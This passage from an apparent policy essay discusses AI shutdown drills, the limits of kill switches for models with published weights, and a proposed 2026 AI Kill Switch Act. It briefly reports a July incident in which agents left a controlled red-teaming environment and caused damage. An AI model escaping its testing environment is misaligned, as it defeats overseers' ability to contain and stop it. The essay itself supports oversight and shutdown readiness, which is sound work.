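- the tool for restoring the newer version stops responding
- the agreed time runs out

As with the stop phrase in other exercises, anyone may call an abort, and the engineers restore the service first.

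A failed test could leave a clinic without the tool that writes up its consultations, or a bank without a system that looks for fraud. Even a successful rollback can break a customer's product if the earlier version formats its answers differently. Agents are a particular problem because they can stop halfway through an action. An agent moving a customer's files may have deleted some from the old location before copying them to the new one. Engineers should let agents finish the step they are on during a test, although in a real emergency they may have to stop them at once. They should practise abrupt stops on a copy of the system, with invented files.

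Before the drill, customers need to know its date and how to report a problem. Those who cannot tolerate a failure should be able to opt out, and the company should offer them a separate test in which they practise switching to their own backup.

A rough calculation can show whether a full test is worth the risk. Suppose the test has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs customers $5 million, which makes its expected cost $100,000. Suppose also that the company has a 10% chance of needing a real emergency shutdown in the coming year, and that each hour of delay would do $1 million of harm. The test is worthwhile if it makes the real shutdown at least an hour faster. Facebook's engineers lost more than an hour because their tools had failed, but a company that has already found its main faults in the earlier stages may save much less time.

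### What a kill switch cannot reach

A company can stop a model only on machines it controls. Bengio and colleagues describe the spread of risks from released weights as irreversible. In an exercise for a model with published weights, the developer's own shutdown should therefore be a small first step. Participants should spend most of their time on the same tasks they would face after a theft of the weights, such as asking hosting companies to remove copies.

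The same limit applies to the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced on 23 July. Lieu wrote that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." He based part of his case on the June shutdown, in which he thought the government had improvised with a trade rule that gave it no option between doing nothing and a worldwide stop.

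The bill would apply to companies that offer others access to a model through an interface or hosted service, if the computing power used to develop the model would cost more than $100 million and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing answers, cut off all users, suspend individual accounts and shut the model down. The homeland security secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", close to the term O'Brien, Ee and Williams used.

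After a serious incident, the secretary could order a company to take any of the required actions. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. An exercise could easily include these duties. For example, the team could receive an order at 5 p.m. on a Friday, and an evaluator could check whether anyone deletes evidence in the rush to comply.

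The bill would achieve little for models with published weights. A developer that also sells access to such a model might have to stop its own service, and so might a large hosting company, but copies elsewhere would keep running. When updating the rules on who is covered, the secretary would have to consider how companies make weights available. Covering more companies would still not give any of them control over copies on other people's machines.

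The bill might not have covered the July incident either. It excludes incidents during red-teaming and other structured testing, and the model that did most of the damage was never offered to customers. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left that environment. But an order to stop should not have to wait until that argument is settled, and a company's most capable models are often ones it has not released yet.

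The bill also requires companies to be able to shut a model down, but it does not require them to practise. A company could comply by having a shutdown command that nobody has ever run, and the government would find out whether it worked only after ordering a shutdown. Congress could fix this by requiring a timed test every year and a report on how long the shutdown took, which copies the company missed and what failed. The bill already exempts nonpublic information that companies submit under it from freedom-of-information requests, so they could report bad results without publishing their weaknesses. The tests would also give the secretary evidence on whether stopping a model could disrupt critical infrastructure, which the bill requires the secretary to consider.
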